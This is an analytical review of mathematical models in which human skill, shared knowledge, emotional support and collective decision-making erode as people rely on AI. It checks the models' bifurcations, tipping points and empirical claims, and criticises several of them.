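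| The learner over- or underestimates the AI | Mathematical analysis |
| Errors count in a different proportion | Formulas for the equilibria, and simulations |
| The learner compares results imperfectly | Simulations |
| The task needs two skills | Simulations |
| The learner also learns from the AI's answers | Formula for the new low-skill state, and simulations |
| The AI improves over time | Approximate analysis, and simulations |
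| The AI does better work for skilled users | Simulations |

Some of these changes noticeably alter the outcome. If learning from the AI's answers is as strong as the decay of unused skill, a learner in the low-skill state has half the AI's skill instead of none, but still delegates everything.

This is a more thorough check than varying κ and Δ alone, because it changes the form of the equations. However, every variant keeps the factor p(1 − p) in the second equation. That factor is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so a learner who delegates nothing never starts, and one who delegates everything never stops, even if the quality of the AI changes. The random errors in the learner's comparisons are also multiplied by this factor, so they vanish at both ends. Like the contact model's assumption that nobody starts unprompted, this doesn't suit software that people can cancel, lose access to or try out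 of curiosity.

### Letting people quit and start

A simple test is to let the learner give up delegating without any prompting, at a rate q:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²] − qp

The term could represent lapsed subscriptions, outages, exams that ban AI, or a wish to do the work oneself. Full delegation is no longer an equilibrium, but the trap persists because an unskilled learner who stops delegating soon finds that the AI does better and starts again. In the main example with q = 0.1, the low-skill state moves to about 2% skill and 95% delegation, and a basin boundary still separates it from the high-skill state.

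As q increases, the low-skill state and the saddle move towards each other and meet in a fold at q ≈ 0.39, where the learner has about 20% skill and delegates two thirds of the tasks. Above that rate, only the high-skill state remains. If getting from 20% to 80% skill takes a year, q = 0.39 means the learner abandons delegation about once every five months on average. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the fold moves to q ≈ 0.63.

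Having two possible outcomes is a robust feature of these equations, but the complete permanence of the low-skill state is an artifact of the factor p(1 − p). Escape from the low-skill state also has hysteresis. If a school pushed q above 0.39 for long enough, say by banning AI in frequent exams, students who had crossed the boundary would keep their skills after the ban ended.

People also start using AI for no particular reason. If tasks switch at random in both directions at rate r, the extra term is r(1 − 2p), and the high-skill state is the fragile one. It disappears in a fold at r ≈ 0.11, or one random switch every 16 or 17 months, where the learner has 66% skill and delegates 20% of the tasks. At higher rates, every learner ends up with little skill. With an AI skill of 0.8, a rate of 0.005, or about one switch in 29 years, is enough to eliminate the high-skill state.

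The difference comes from how strongly each state attracts. Near the low-skill state, the pull towards full delegation is κ[1 − (1 − a)²], or 2.25 in the main example. Near the high-skill state, the pull towards no delegation is κ(1 − a)², or 0.75, and it falls to 0.12 when a = 0.8. (Huang and Vishnoi swap these two rates in their proof, which doesn't affect their theorems but matters when the AI is nearly perfect.) In this model, a society that wants to keep its skills should therefore worry as much about casual experimentation as about people who can't stop delegating.

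Huang and Vishnoi remark that both stable states are non-hyperbolic. The rule that hyperbolic equilibria survive small changes to the equations doesn't cover such states, so tests like the ones above are necessary. If the learner delegates everything, for example, skill follows ds/dt = −Δs²(1 − s). The right-hand side has a slope of zero at s = 0, so the decay keeps slowing, and a learner who started at 50% still has about 1% skill after 50 units.

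Near this state, the skill equation is approximately ds/dt = s[(1 − p) − Δs]. This is the transcritical form with m = 1 − p, and full delegation (p = 1) puts m exactly at its critical value of zero. Quitting makes m slightly positive, which raises the stable level of skill from zero to about (1 − p)/Δ. The low-skill state therefore shifts slightly instead of disappearing.

In the general version of the model, unused skill decays to a default level, which Huang and Vishnoi set to zero to simplify the main analysis. With any positive default level, the low-skill state is hyperbolic, so it survives small changes without a special argument.

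### When AI matches the best human

As a approaches 1, the saddle moves towards the high-skill state, and they merge when a = 1. Huang and Vishnoi proved that at this point every learner who delegates anything eventually loses all skill, but the loss can be slow. A learner with 98% skill who delegates 1% of tasks takes more than 400 time units, or over 60 years on the same scale as before, to drift away from the high-skill state.

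The critical value of exactly 1 is a knife-edge result because it assumes that learners care only about errors. Suppose doing the work oneself brings a small bonus of 0.01, in the same units as the errors. The learner then treats a perfect AI as if its skill were 0.9, and the high-skill state remains stable. If delegating brings the bonus of 0.01 instead, because it saves effort, the high-skill state loses its stability at a = 0.9. In general, a bonus of c for delegating moves the critical AI skill to 1 − √c. Because of the square root, omitting even a small bonus shifts the critical value considerably, as in the unfolded transcritical bifurcation.

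A less visible assumption is that a person who keeps practising eventually makes no errors. Someone who practises therefore always overtakes an imperfect AI, which is why the high-skill state exists for every a below 1. For a task that AI does better than any person ever could, only the low-skill state exists in the equations. Pocket calculators already do long division better than people, yet schools still teach it, because students aren't free to choose whichever method makes fewer errors.

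Huang and Vishnoi also simulated an AI whose skill rises towards 1 without ever reaching it. They describe a boundary that slides down past one learner after another, with two outcomes still possible. That is fair for any limited period, but in the very long run the equations allow only one outcome, because the pull towards independence fades before any learner's delegation reaches zero. If the AI stopped improving at 0.9, both outcomes would remain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. In this model, whether the high-skill state survives depends on that assumption.

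The model has not been tested on real data. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate a, κ and Δ from records of which tasks people delegate and how well they do on random tasks without AI, but the figures in their worked example are invented. They say the proposed mechanism would be in doubt if people's positions relative to the estimated boundary didn't predict their later skill, or if better AI didn't move the boundary.

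### A threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a more specific claim. They write that human capability collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85, and that the collapse is irreversible in practice. Their model describes a population with average skill H and average delegation D, and AI capability K:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

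People learn at rate α from the tasks they still do, and forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The small constant ε lets them relearn a skill they have completely lost. Delegation grows if the AI is more capable than the people, and also because people copy others who delegate, a social pressure of strength δ. The baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

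The model's structure is close to that of Huang and Vishnoi. The autonomous state, with H = 1 and D = 0, is stable for every K below 1. The dependent state, with H = 0 and D = 1, is always stable. A saddle lies between them and merges with the autonomous state at K = 1, where the autonomous state loses its stability in what Park and colleagues call a transcritical bifurcation. In the equations, the number and stability of the equilibria do not change at K = 0.85.

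The figure of 0.85 comes from an agent-based simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. Each run started with an average skill of about 0.8 and average delegation of about 0.1, and the AI was unavailable in 5% of the steps. Park and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each of 50 values of K, averaged the skill over the last 20 steps, and defined the threshold as the value of K where this average fell fastest.

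| AI capability K | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

At the steepest point, raising K by 0.01 lowers the average skill by about 0.12. As in the simulations of Brock and Durlauf's model, such a rapid decline does not necessarily mean that there are two stable states.

Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random fluctuations that push individuals across the basin boundary before the bifurcation happens. But the equations produce a collapse below K = 1 without any randomness. If H starts at 0.8 and D at 0.1, with the baseline values and no outages, the population keeps its skills at K = 0.74 and loses them at K = 0.75. The equilibria are of the same kind at both values, but the basin boundary has moved past the starting point. A population that starts with 98% skill and 5% delegation keeps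 its skills even at K = 0.9.

The collapse point therefore depends on where the population begins, so 0.85 can't be a property of AI capability alone. The simulated value is probably higher than 0.75 because of the outages and another setting, scope (the share of tasks that AI can do), which was set to 0.7. Scope doesn't appear in the two equations or in the paper's step-by-step description of the simulation, so readers can't tell from these how it affects the result.

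The evidence doesn't support Park and colleagues' claim that the threshold is a structural feature of any system that combines logistic learning with forgetting through disuse, rather than a numerical artifact. They base this on the threshold staying between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the parameters. But any curve that falls from high to low has a steepest point, so they were guaranteed to find one for every parameter value. According to the supplement, the reported ranges also come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values. And if delegation is fixed, the first equation still combines logistic learning with forgetting but has only one stable level of skill. Two stable states appear only when people's skill also affects how much they delegate.

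The policy conclusion depends on both the threshold and how K is measured. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on a professional test by the score of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average it over four tests. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so they conclude that AI passed the threshold with GPT-4. However, the comparison K − H only makes sense if K and H are on the same scale, and a ratio of test scores need not be on the same scale as H.

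The cap also makes the result less reassuring, because a capped ratio can't show that an AI does better than experts, and GPT-4.1 reaches the cap on two of the four tests. The equations' actual bifurcation is at K = 1. If current models are past that point in some skills, the important question is whether people in those fields delegate only according to performance and social pressure, as the second equation assumes.

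### Social pressure that works one way

The social term is always positive, so people in the model copy those who delegate and never copy those who don't. With the baseline values, this pressure can sustain delegation even when the AI performs worse than people. Suppose almost everyone delegates, everyone is still fully skilled, and the AI's capability is only 0.1. People's better performance pushes delegation down with a strength of 0.45, but social pressure pushes it up with a strength of 0.5. People therefore keep delegating to an AI that performs far worse than they do, until their own skill is gone.

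In Brock and Durlauf's model, by contrast, people conform to whichever choice is more common. They can do the same in this model if δ multiplies 2D − 1 instead of D, so that peer pressure favours delegation only when more than half of the tasks are delegated. The autonomous state is then stable until K exceeds 1 + δ/γ, which is 2 with the baseline values. A population that starts where the simulations did would keep its skills even if the AI were as capable as the best human. The dependent state also remains stable. The assumed form of peer pressure therefore determines whether AI that matches people makes them dependent, and the paper's data provide no evidence for either form.

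The quitting test also measures how much social pressure contributes. With K = 0.85, the dependent state survives until people abandon delegation at a rate of about 0.26 per step, compared with about 0.14 without social pressure. If a person without AI takes a year to get from 20% to 80% skill, a rate of 0.26 means quitting about every four weeks. This trap is much harder to leave than the one in Huang and Vishnoi's main example, where quitting every five months was enough, mainly because delegation here adjusts about ten times as fast as skill.

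Park and colleagues simulated policies that work somewhat like forced quitting. With K = 0.9, final average skill was 0.159 without a policy, 0.305 if people had to do 20% of their tasks without AI, and 0.528 if they had to do 40%. Making the AI unavailable in 25% of the steps raised average skill from 0.127 to 0.346. These gains are large in relative terms, but a society with 30% of its potential skill has still lost most of it. The averages rise smoothly with the amount of practice, so they don't show a threshold at which the population escapes low skill.

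A natural objection to the model is that people may spend the time they save learning something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version. Total skill rises slightly if AI can replace only one skill and people put all the saved time into the other, but both skills collapse if AI can replace both. This supports the view that the range of tasks AI can do matters, although it relies on the same assumptions about delegation as the original model.

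### How long recovery takes

Park and colleagues' own calculations don't support their claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They argue that learning from near zero is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss, but with the baseline values, skill comes back faster than it was lost. Their sensitivity analysis reports recovery times between 28 and 78 time units, depending on ε, and the first equation gives almost the same numbers for the time it takes to get from 1% to 50% skill when nobody delegates. A population that delegates everything takes about 130 units to fall from 50% to 1%.

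The supplement gives a figure of about 2,000 units to get from zero to 50%, but solving the equation gives about 92. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), which would be the right order of magnitude if people kept learning as slowly as they do at zero skill. But in the equation, learning speeds up as skill increases, so the population learns that slowly only in the early part of the recovery.

The claim about centuries fails under any choice of time unit. For 92 units to last 200 years, each unit would have to be more than two years long. A decade of complete delegation would then be fewer than five units, and the society would lose only about 13% of its skill in that time.

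Dependence lasts in these equations mainly because people keep delegating, and less because relearning is difficult. The recovery times all assume that D stays at zero. If the AI remains available and people are free to use it, unskilled people return to delegating and skill doesn't recover at all. Within its assumptions, the model is therefore evidence for a trap that individuals wouldn't choose to leave, but not for a loss that a society couldn't reverse if it stopped delegating. Recovery times could differ in models where people or institutions remember lost skills.

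### The fit to test scores

Park and colleagues' main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters shared by all countries, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, it does better than an exponential decline with 16 parameters and separate straight lines with 30.

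Park and colleagues fit only the first equation, using outside data on each country's rate of internet adoption for delegation. The second equation contains the feedback from lower skill to more delegation, which both the tipping and the dependent state require. When delegation is set from outside the model, the first equation has one stable level of skill for each level of delegation, so it could fit the scores perfectly whether or not a basin boundary exists.

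The high percentage is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because average scores differ much more between countries such as Indonesia and Finland than they change within one country over two decades. A model that starts each country near its first score can therefore explain most of the variation while predicting hardly any change. The first equation also needs a starting skill for every country. Those values probably came from the 2003 scores, and if so, the model used more than three numbers to fit the data.

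The estimated learning rate of 0.013 and forgetting rate of 0.004 also imply that skill eventually falls to almost nothing wherever delegation stays above roughly 76%. A country with 90% internet adoption would decline over several centuries to a mathematics score of about 4 points, on a scale where the average in 2003 was 500. This odd result probably arises because internet adoption is a poor stand-in for delegation, since being online is very different from delegating 90% of one's mathematics. The data also end in 2022, before students used generative AI widely.

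Park and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that observational data can't establish that technology caused the decline. They write that current evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay, but not the model's two stable states or its critical threshold. They recommend treating the threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact" until long-term studies test those predictions. They propose looking for a sudden drop in skill as AI performance rises, and a recovery after AI is removed that is much slower than the loss.

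## Models of society-wide collapse: shared knowledge and contagion

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, one learner's loss of skill doesn't affect the others. But people also draw on knowledge that a community builds up. A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis helps one patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives people good advice about their own cases and they stop working things out for themselves.

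### How effort feeds shared knowledge

In each period of the model, everyone makes one prediction about a general matter that is the same for everybody, such as how a disease works, and another about their own situation, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. A prediction is correct if it falls within one unit of the truth. In the simplest version, a person earns 1 if both are correct and 0 otherwise.

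A person's effort gives them private information about their own situation and, as a by-product, adds a little to the community's general knowledge. Each person's contribution is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. In the main version of the model, AI supplies information only about people's own situations.

Let X be the community's general knowledge, measured as precision (one divided by the variance of its error). Each person's effort is

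e = [P(X) × g]^ε

P(X) is the chance that the general prediction is correct, and g is how much a little more effort raises the chance that the personal prediction is correct. Better AI lowers g. The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its return changes by 1%.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and new financial products appear. Acemoglu and colleagues represent this by adding a constant v to the variance in every period, so that

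X(t + 1) = 1 / [v + 1/(X(t) + Se)]

where S measures how much the community learns from its members' effort. S is larger if more people share what they learn. However large S is, X can't exceed 1/v.

As in the riot model, the steady states are the points where this curve meets the 45-degree line. Zero is always one of them, because if the community has no general knowledge, knowing about one's own situation brings no benefit, so nobody makes any effort.

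Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if ε is below 4, there is exactly one steady state besides zero, and every community that starts with any knowledge ends up there. If ε is above 4, zero is stable. As long as the AI's precision, τ, is below a critical value, there is also a stable high-knowledge state, and an unstable state between the two separates their basins of attraction. As τ rises, the high-knowledge state falls and the unstable state rises until they meet and disappear in a fold bifurcation.

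The example in the table uses ε = 5, S = 1,000,000 and v = 1. People who make no effort and use no AI are right about their own situation 68% of the time.

| AI precision τ | Chance of being right about one's own situation | High state, as a share of maximum knowledge | Basin boundary | Tasks that succeed in the high state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 99% | 0.001% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 92% | 0.1% | 52% |
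| 1.0 | 84% | 45% | 9% | 42% |
| 1.05 (the fold) | 85% | 24% | 24% | 32% |

Better AI helps at first, because people judge their own situations more accurately while general knowledge barely declines. In this example, the success rate peaks when τ is about 0.6. Just beyond the fold, general knowledge falls toward zero, and the success rate falls too. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this rise and fall occurs for a wide range of parameter values.

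They use "tipping point" for the AI precision at the fold, whereas a public summary by the MIT Stone Center uses it for the critical stock of knowledge. The first is a parameter value, like the critical spread of thresholds in Granovetter's crowd, and the second is a state, like the 14 rioters in that crowd. A community can fall below the critical stock without any change in AI, for instance if a war kills most of its teachers.

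The fold also has hysteresis, but in this example a society would remain able to recover for a very long time. With no AI, the basin boundary is at 0.001% of maximum knowledge. Even if nobody learned anything, a community that started near the maximum would have half of it after one period, a tenth after nine and 1% after 99. It would take about 70,000 periods to fall below the boundary. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator suppress AI recommendations until knowledge has recovered past the boundary, then permit them up to the precision that maximises welfare. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse.

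The history of knowledge limits which parameter values are plausible. If ε were 10 and the other values stayed the same, the high state would not exist even without AI, so the community could never have built up much general knowledge. For the same reason, the basin boundary before AI must have been below what our ancestors knew when they started, unless knowledge also came from somewhere else.

When the elasticity is below 4, there is no fold, but a community can still lose almost all its knowledge. With ε = 3 in the same example, knowledge is still above 99% of its maximum at τ = 1.05, then falls continuously to 24% at τ = 4.45 and 0.2% at τ = 6. The community passes no tipping point, and it would regain its knowledge if the AI became less precise.

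### Where the 4 comes from

The critical elasticity depends on two powers of X. When a community knows very little, its guesses about the general matter spread over a range proportional to 1/√X. The range that counts as correct has a fixed size, so the chance of a correct guess is proportional to √X, and effort is proportional to X^(ε/2).

Adding v to the variance lowers X by about vX² each period, so if X halves, this loss falls to a quarter. If ε = 3, effort falls to 35% of its old level, which is still more than enough to offset the loss. If ε = 5, effort falls to 18%, which is too little to offset it. Effort and loss fall in the same proportion when ε/2 = 2, so the critical elasticity is 4.

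Suppose instead that the payoff rises as X^a near zero. Effort is then proportional to X^(aε), and the critical elasticity is

ε = 2/a

The square root, a = 1/2, comes from requiring one general prediction to fall within a fixed range. If a task requires two independent general predictions, and the community is equally ignorant about both, the chance of getting both right is proportional to X and the critical elasticity is 2.

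The critical elasticity depends just as much on the form of the loss. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model, the community loses a fixed percentage of its knowledge each period, so the loss is proportional to X instead of X². The critical elasticity is then 1/a, or 2 with the original square root. Acemoglu and colleagues varied a third feature, the link between effort and its public by-product. If the by-product is proportional to e^β, the critical value becomes 4/β.

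So a critical elasticity exists under all these changes, but its value of 4 is specific to one set of functions. An estimate of ε from real data can be compared with 4 only if the square root and the random drift also describe the field being studied.

### How strongly people respond

An elasticity of 4 is large, since it means that a 10% higher return to effort raises effort by 46%. The closest estimates come from research on work and pay. Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2024), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply*, collected over 700 estimates of how much people's willingness to work responds to economic conditions. The average was 0.5, both for how much people work and for whether they work at all, and they found that publication bias had exaggerated it. Cala, Havranek and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, examined 1,568 estimates of the effect of financial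 incentives on performance. After correcting for publication bias, they found zero or tiny effects in field experiments.

If learning responds as work does, the original model has no knowledge trap. To lower the critical elasticity to 0.5, the parameter *a* would have to be 4, meaning a task would require eight independent general predictions.

Learning in one subject may be more elastic than work as a whole, because people can easily put their effort elsewhere. A programmer who no longer gains much from studying a database might study something else without working any less. However, nobody has measured elasticities for such narrow fields.

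Kallel and El Louadi rightly call the elasticity the model's key unmeasured parameter. They expect it to be low for doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences and reputations depend on continued effort, and higher where nobody monitors effort. They propose estimating it by comparing groups that receive AI assistants at different times and measuring how much each group contributes to shared repositories and documentation.

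However, they define the elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the 4 is the response of effort to its return. The difference matters for the evidence they cite from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT halved the return to working out an answer, that fall implies an elasticity of about 0.4. If it lowered the return by only 7%, the same fall implies an elasticity of 4. To tell which elasticity is right, researchers would need to measure the return as well as the effort. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may also have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis.

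### Collapse that stops above zero

Complete collapse depends on two assumptions in the main model. One is that knowledge about one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. The other is that general knowledge comes only from people's efforts to improve their own predictions.

A farmer who knows which of her fields floods can use that fact without understanding hydrology. If personal knowledge alone earns a share of the full payoff, people make some effort even when general knowledge, X, is zero, so zero is no longer a steady state. A small share still leaves a trap just above zero. In the example with ε = 5, a share above about 3.6% also removes the fold, and general knowledge then declines continuously as AI improves.

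An inflow of general knowledge that doesn't depend on people's incentives has a similar effect. Acemoglu and colleagues considered synthetic data, which AI generates and can check for itself, as in mathematics and games. They proved that with any such inflow the lowest steady state is above zero, and that both the lowest and highest steady states still fall as AI advice becomes more precise. Their proof doesn't show whether the two still differ, so the fold could be gone.

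Adding a constant inflow to the example answers this for one set of parameters. The table gives the inflow per period as a share of maximum knowledge.

| Inflow per period | Knowledge it sustains if nobody makes any effort | AI precision at which there are two stable states |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | any below 1.05 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.76 to 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.90 to 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1.03 to 1.05 |
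| 0.25% | 5% | none |

The fold vanishes when the inflow exceeds about 0.23%. Smaller inflows leave the fold almost where it was but make the collapse much easier to undo. With an inflow of 0.1%, a society that has collapsed recovers if AI precision drops from 1.05 to just below 1.03, whereas with no inflow it might not recover even if AI disappeared. The inflow needed to remove the fold depends strongly on the elasticity ε. If ε is 10 and the community is large enough to have a high state, it is about 15%.

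Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues for such an inflow from people. In the model, everyone is identical and lives for one period, but in real societies older experts teach, edit and correct others for reasons that have little to do with improving their own next decision, so AI advice doesn't discourage them. Robbins concludes that zero is no longer a steady state and that this alters the trap. The first claim holds however few such experts there are. Whether they also remove the trap depends on how much they contribute, as the table shows.

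Differences in elasticity between people lead to the same conclusion. Near zero, people with the lowest elasticity supply nearly all the effort, because everyone else has practically stopped. If even a small share of people have an elasticity below 4, zero is unstable, whatever the average elasticity.

Kallel and El Louadi also stress that AI itself can add to general knowledge. Their example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. In fields like this, the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is already false. AI may also make it easier to pool what people learn, which raises S. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, as AI becomes extremely precise, this preserves the high state only if pooling improves very quickly. With ε = 5, S would have to grow more than twelvefold for each extra unit of precision.

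Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "knife-edge" only for ε below 4, where a community stays at zero knowledge only if it starts at exactly zero. When ε is above 4, the fold and the basin boundary survive small changes to the assumptions, but adding any inflow of knowledge stops the fall above zero. A more defensible claim than complete collapse is that general knowledge could drop abruptly to a low level in a field where effort is very elastic, AI contributes little that is new, and few people teach for other reasons.

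### Reliance that spreads like an infection

AI use can also spread from person to person, as people recommend it and it comes to seem normal. Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, applies the mathematics of epidemics to people who turn to AI for advice and emotional support. Let x be the share of people who use AI casually for this, y the share who depend on it, and h the share who rely on other people. R is relational capital, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much trusted, satisfying human support is available:

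dx/dt = Λ(x + y)h − (κ + δ)x

dy/dt = κx − Γy

dR/dt = ρh(1 − R) − σ(y + θx)R

Casual and dependent AI users both attract non-users at a rate Λ = β₀ + β₁(1 − R), which is higher when relational capital R, the strength of human support, is low. Casual users become dependent at rate κ or stop at rate δ. Dependent users stop at a rate Γ = γ₀ + γ₁R, which is lower when R is low. People who rely on each other rebuild R at rate ρ. Dependent use erodes it at rate σ, and casual use at only a fraction θ of that rate.

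The invasion number is the average number of non-users whom one new casual user draws in, directly or after becoming dependent, when almost nobody else uses AI and human support is intact:

β₀ × [1/(κ + δ) + κ/((κ + δ)(γ₀ + γ₁))]

The first term in the brackets is the average time spent as a casual user. The second is the chance of becoming dependent multiplied by the average time spent dependent. In Wang's example, these are 2.07 and 1.38 units of time, and β₀ is 0.2465, so the invasion number is 0.85. When there are only a few users, they recruit too few people to replace themselves, and AI use dies out.

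If the invasion number rises past 1, the state without AI becomes unstable in a transcritical bifurcation. In the ordinary, or forward, case, the share of users then grows gradually from zero. In a backward bifurcation, the branch of states with some AI use bends the other way, so it already exists when the invasion number is below 1. Wang proved that the bifurcation is backward if

(σ/ρ)(θΓ₁ + κ)(β₁n² + γ₁κK) > KΓ₁n²

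where K = κ + δ, Γ₁ = γ₀ + γ₁ and n = Γ₁ + κ. The left side measures how much AI use damages human support and how much that damage speeds up adoption and slows down quitting. The right side measures the brake that comes from having fewer non-users left to recruit. In the example the left side is 0.285 and the right side 0.168, so the bifurcation is backward. It would be forward if β₁, the extra pull of AI when human support is weak, were below about 0.31 instead of 0.6.

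The backward branch is unstable near the threshold, but it turns around at a fold where the invasion number is about 0.69 and continues as a stable state of high reliance. At an invasion number of 0.85, AI use can therefore either die out or settle at high reliance. In the high-reliance state, 26% of people use AI casually, 48% depend on it, and relational capital is 0.29. The saddle on the basin boundary has 12% casual users, 9% dependent users and relational capital of 0.83. AI use dies out if it starts with a small group, but a large shock, such as the collapse of a town's clubs and churches, can push the same population into the high-reliance state.

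The trap exists only when feedback is strong, with β₁ at least about 0.50 if the other values are unchanged. Wang also gives a condition that guarantees recovery from any starting point, but in this example no value of β₁, even zero, satisfies it. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, so failing it doesn't mean there is a trap.

### Starting without being asked

In Wang's equations, as in the simpler contact model, people start using AI only after meeting a user. If a share w of non-users instead started without any contact in each unit of time, this would add the term wh to the first equation.

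In the forward case, the threshold at an invasion number of 1 disappears, as it did in the contact model. For example, with β₁ = 0.1 and w at 1%, the share of people using AI rises smoothly from 17% at an invasion number of 0.9 to 31% at 1.1.

In the backward case, the state with little AI use survives while w is small. With Wang's original values, the share of users in this state rises from zero to about 11% as w rises to about 0.23%. The state then merges with the unstable state and disappears in a fold, leaving only the high-reliance state. If the unit of time is a month, a w of 0.23% amounts to fewer than 3% of non-users a year. The value of w at the fold grows roughly with the square of the distance from the threshold, so it is about 0.65% when the invasion number is 0.75.

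Unprompted adoption therefore removes the tipping point at an invasion number of 1 and creates another at a critical value of w. Steady advertising could move a society to the high-reliance state even if each user, on average, recruits fewer than one other. Whether this could happen in a real society depends on the strength of the feedback between AI use and human support, and Wang's values for it are illustrative. The studies cited in the paper support the direction of the feedback but provide little evidence of its strength. In a four-week randomised study, for example, people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier, but loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

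Connections between groups shift the invasion threshold too. Wang places the same equations on a network of groups such as classrooms and workplaces, where users in one group also attract non-users in others. The invasion number becomes

(β₀ + ηϱ)(Γ₁ + κ) / (KΓ₁)

where η is the strength of contact between groups and ϱ, the spectral radius, measures how much the network amplifies exposure. If every group has the same total weight of connections to others, ϱ is that weight. In a simulation of 30 groups with ϱ = 1, raising η from 0 to 0.08 raises the invasion number from 0.85 to 1.13, and a few users in one group are enough to bring all the groups into the high-reliance state. The critical η is about 0.044.

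An invasion threshold describes only what happens to a population with almost no users. In a society where a fifth of people already seek advice from AI, whether reliance grows or fades depends on which side of the basin boundary the society is on, so relational capital matters as much as the number of users. A campaign that brought the invasion number back below 1 would not move a population out of the high-reliance state unless it lowered the number to the fold at 0.69.

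### An end state is not a threshold

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, model the loss of control over collective decisions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing with each other, and minimal if it needs all of them to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems belong to them.

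Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which humans could lose influence. Organisations could remove people from decisions, give AI systems a vote, or let AI choose which options people see. The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They treat reaching this state as irreversible and suggest monitoring how far away it is.

A committee of nine that decides by majority illustrates the measures. It has 126 minimal decisive coalitions, each with five members. If AI systems replace the members one at a time, the number of minimal coalitions made up entirely of humans falls from 126 to 56, 21, 6, 1 and finally 0, when AI systems hold five seats. The count could serve as an early warning, since more than half of the all-human coalitions are gone after the first replacement. But the falling count doesn't make any step harder to reverse than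 the one before. If an elected government appoints the committee, it can put the humans back at any stage.

Whether the replacements can be reversed depends on who controls the membership. If the committee chooses its own members and needs six votes, the five remaining humans can no longer restore a seat by themselves once AI systems hold four. If it needs only five votes, they lose that ability one replacement later. In both cases the rule for changing members sets the critical point, which the committee reaches long before the terminal state.

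A model can also move toward an end state without crossing a threshold. Suppose that each year 2% of the decisions still made by humans pass to AI and none return. AI's share of decisions then approaches 100% from every starting point, so there is no basin boundary. The 100% end state depends on no decisions returning. If humans take back 0.5% of AI's decisions each year, AI's share settles at 80%.

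In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the end state hypothetical and gives three reasons why people might not be able to leave it. AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These feedbacks are plausible and much like those in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they are additional to the end state and don't follow from it. To look for a threshold, a modeller would first have to write them as equations.

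## Whether dependence on AI can be reversed

Boudreaux gave three reasons why people might be unable to take decisions back from AI, one of which was that they might have lost the skills. This is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can test what people can do without AI before and after they rely on it. Two papers from late 2026 model a population in which people lose skill by using AI and regain it by practising.

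### When losing skill creates two stable states

In the model by Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, each person works either alone or with AI. In their main example, someone who works alone earns an amount equal to their own skill, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who works with AI earns

b − cx

where b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people who use it, and c measures crowding. AI outputs resemble each other, so each one is worth less when many people use AI. The skill of someone who works alone climbs towards 1, while an AI user's skill falls towards a floor η. From time to time, each person looks at someone else chosen at random and may copy their way of working, with a higher probability if it earns more. People also switch for no particular reason at a low rate m.

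Suppose first that everyone has the average skill. Once skills have settled, this average is 1 − (1 − η)x, so the advantage of AI over working alone is

b − 1 + (1 − η − c)x

Each additional user makes AI more attractive by lowering the average skill, and less attractive by adding to crowding. If the effect on skill is stronger, adoption encourages further adoption. For example, let η = 0, c = 0.25, b = 0.6 and m = 0.002. The advantage of AI is then −0.4 + 0.75x, where x is the share of people using it, so the advantage is positive only when more than about 53% of people use AI. The population has two stable states, with about 0.5% and 99.4% of people using AI.

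If b rises slowly from a low level, almost everyone keeps working alone until b reaches a fold at 0.925, where nearly the whole population adopts AI. People don't give it up again until b has fallen to 0.325. Frigerio and colleagues proved that two stable states exist for some values of b exactly when

1 − η − c > 8m

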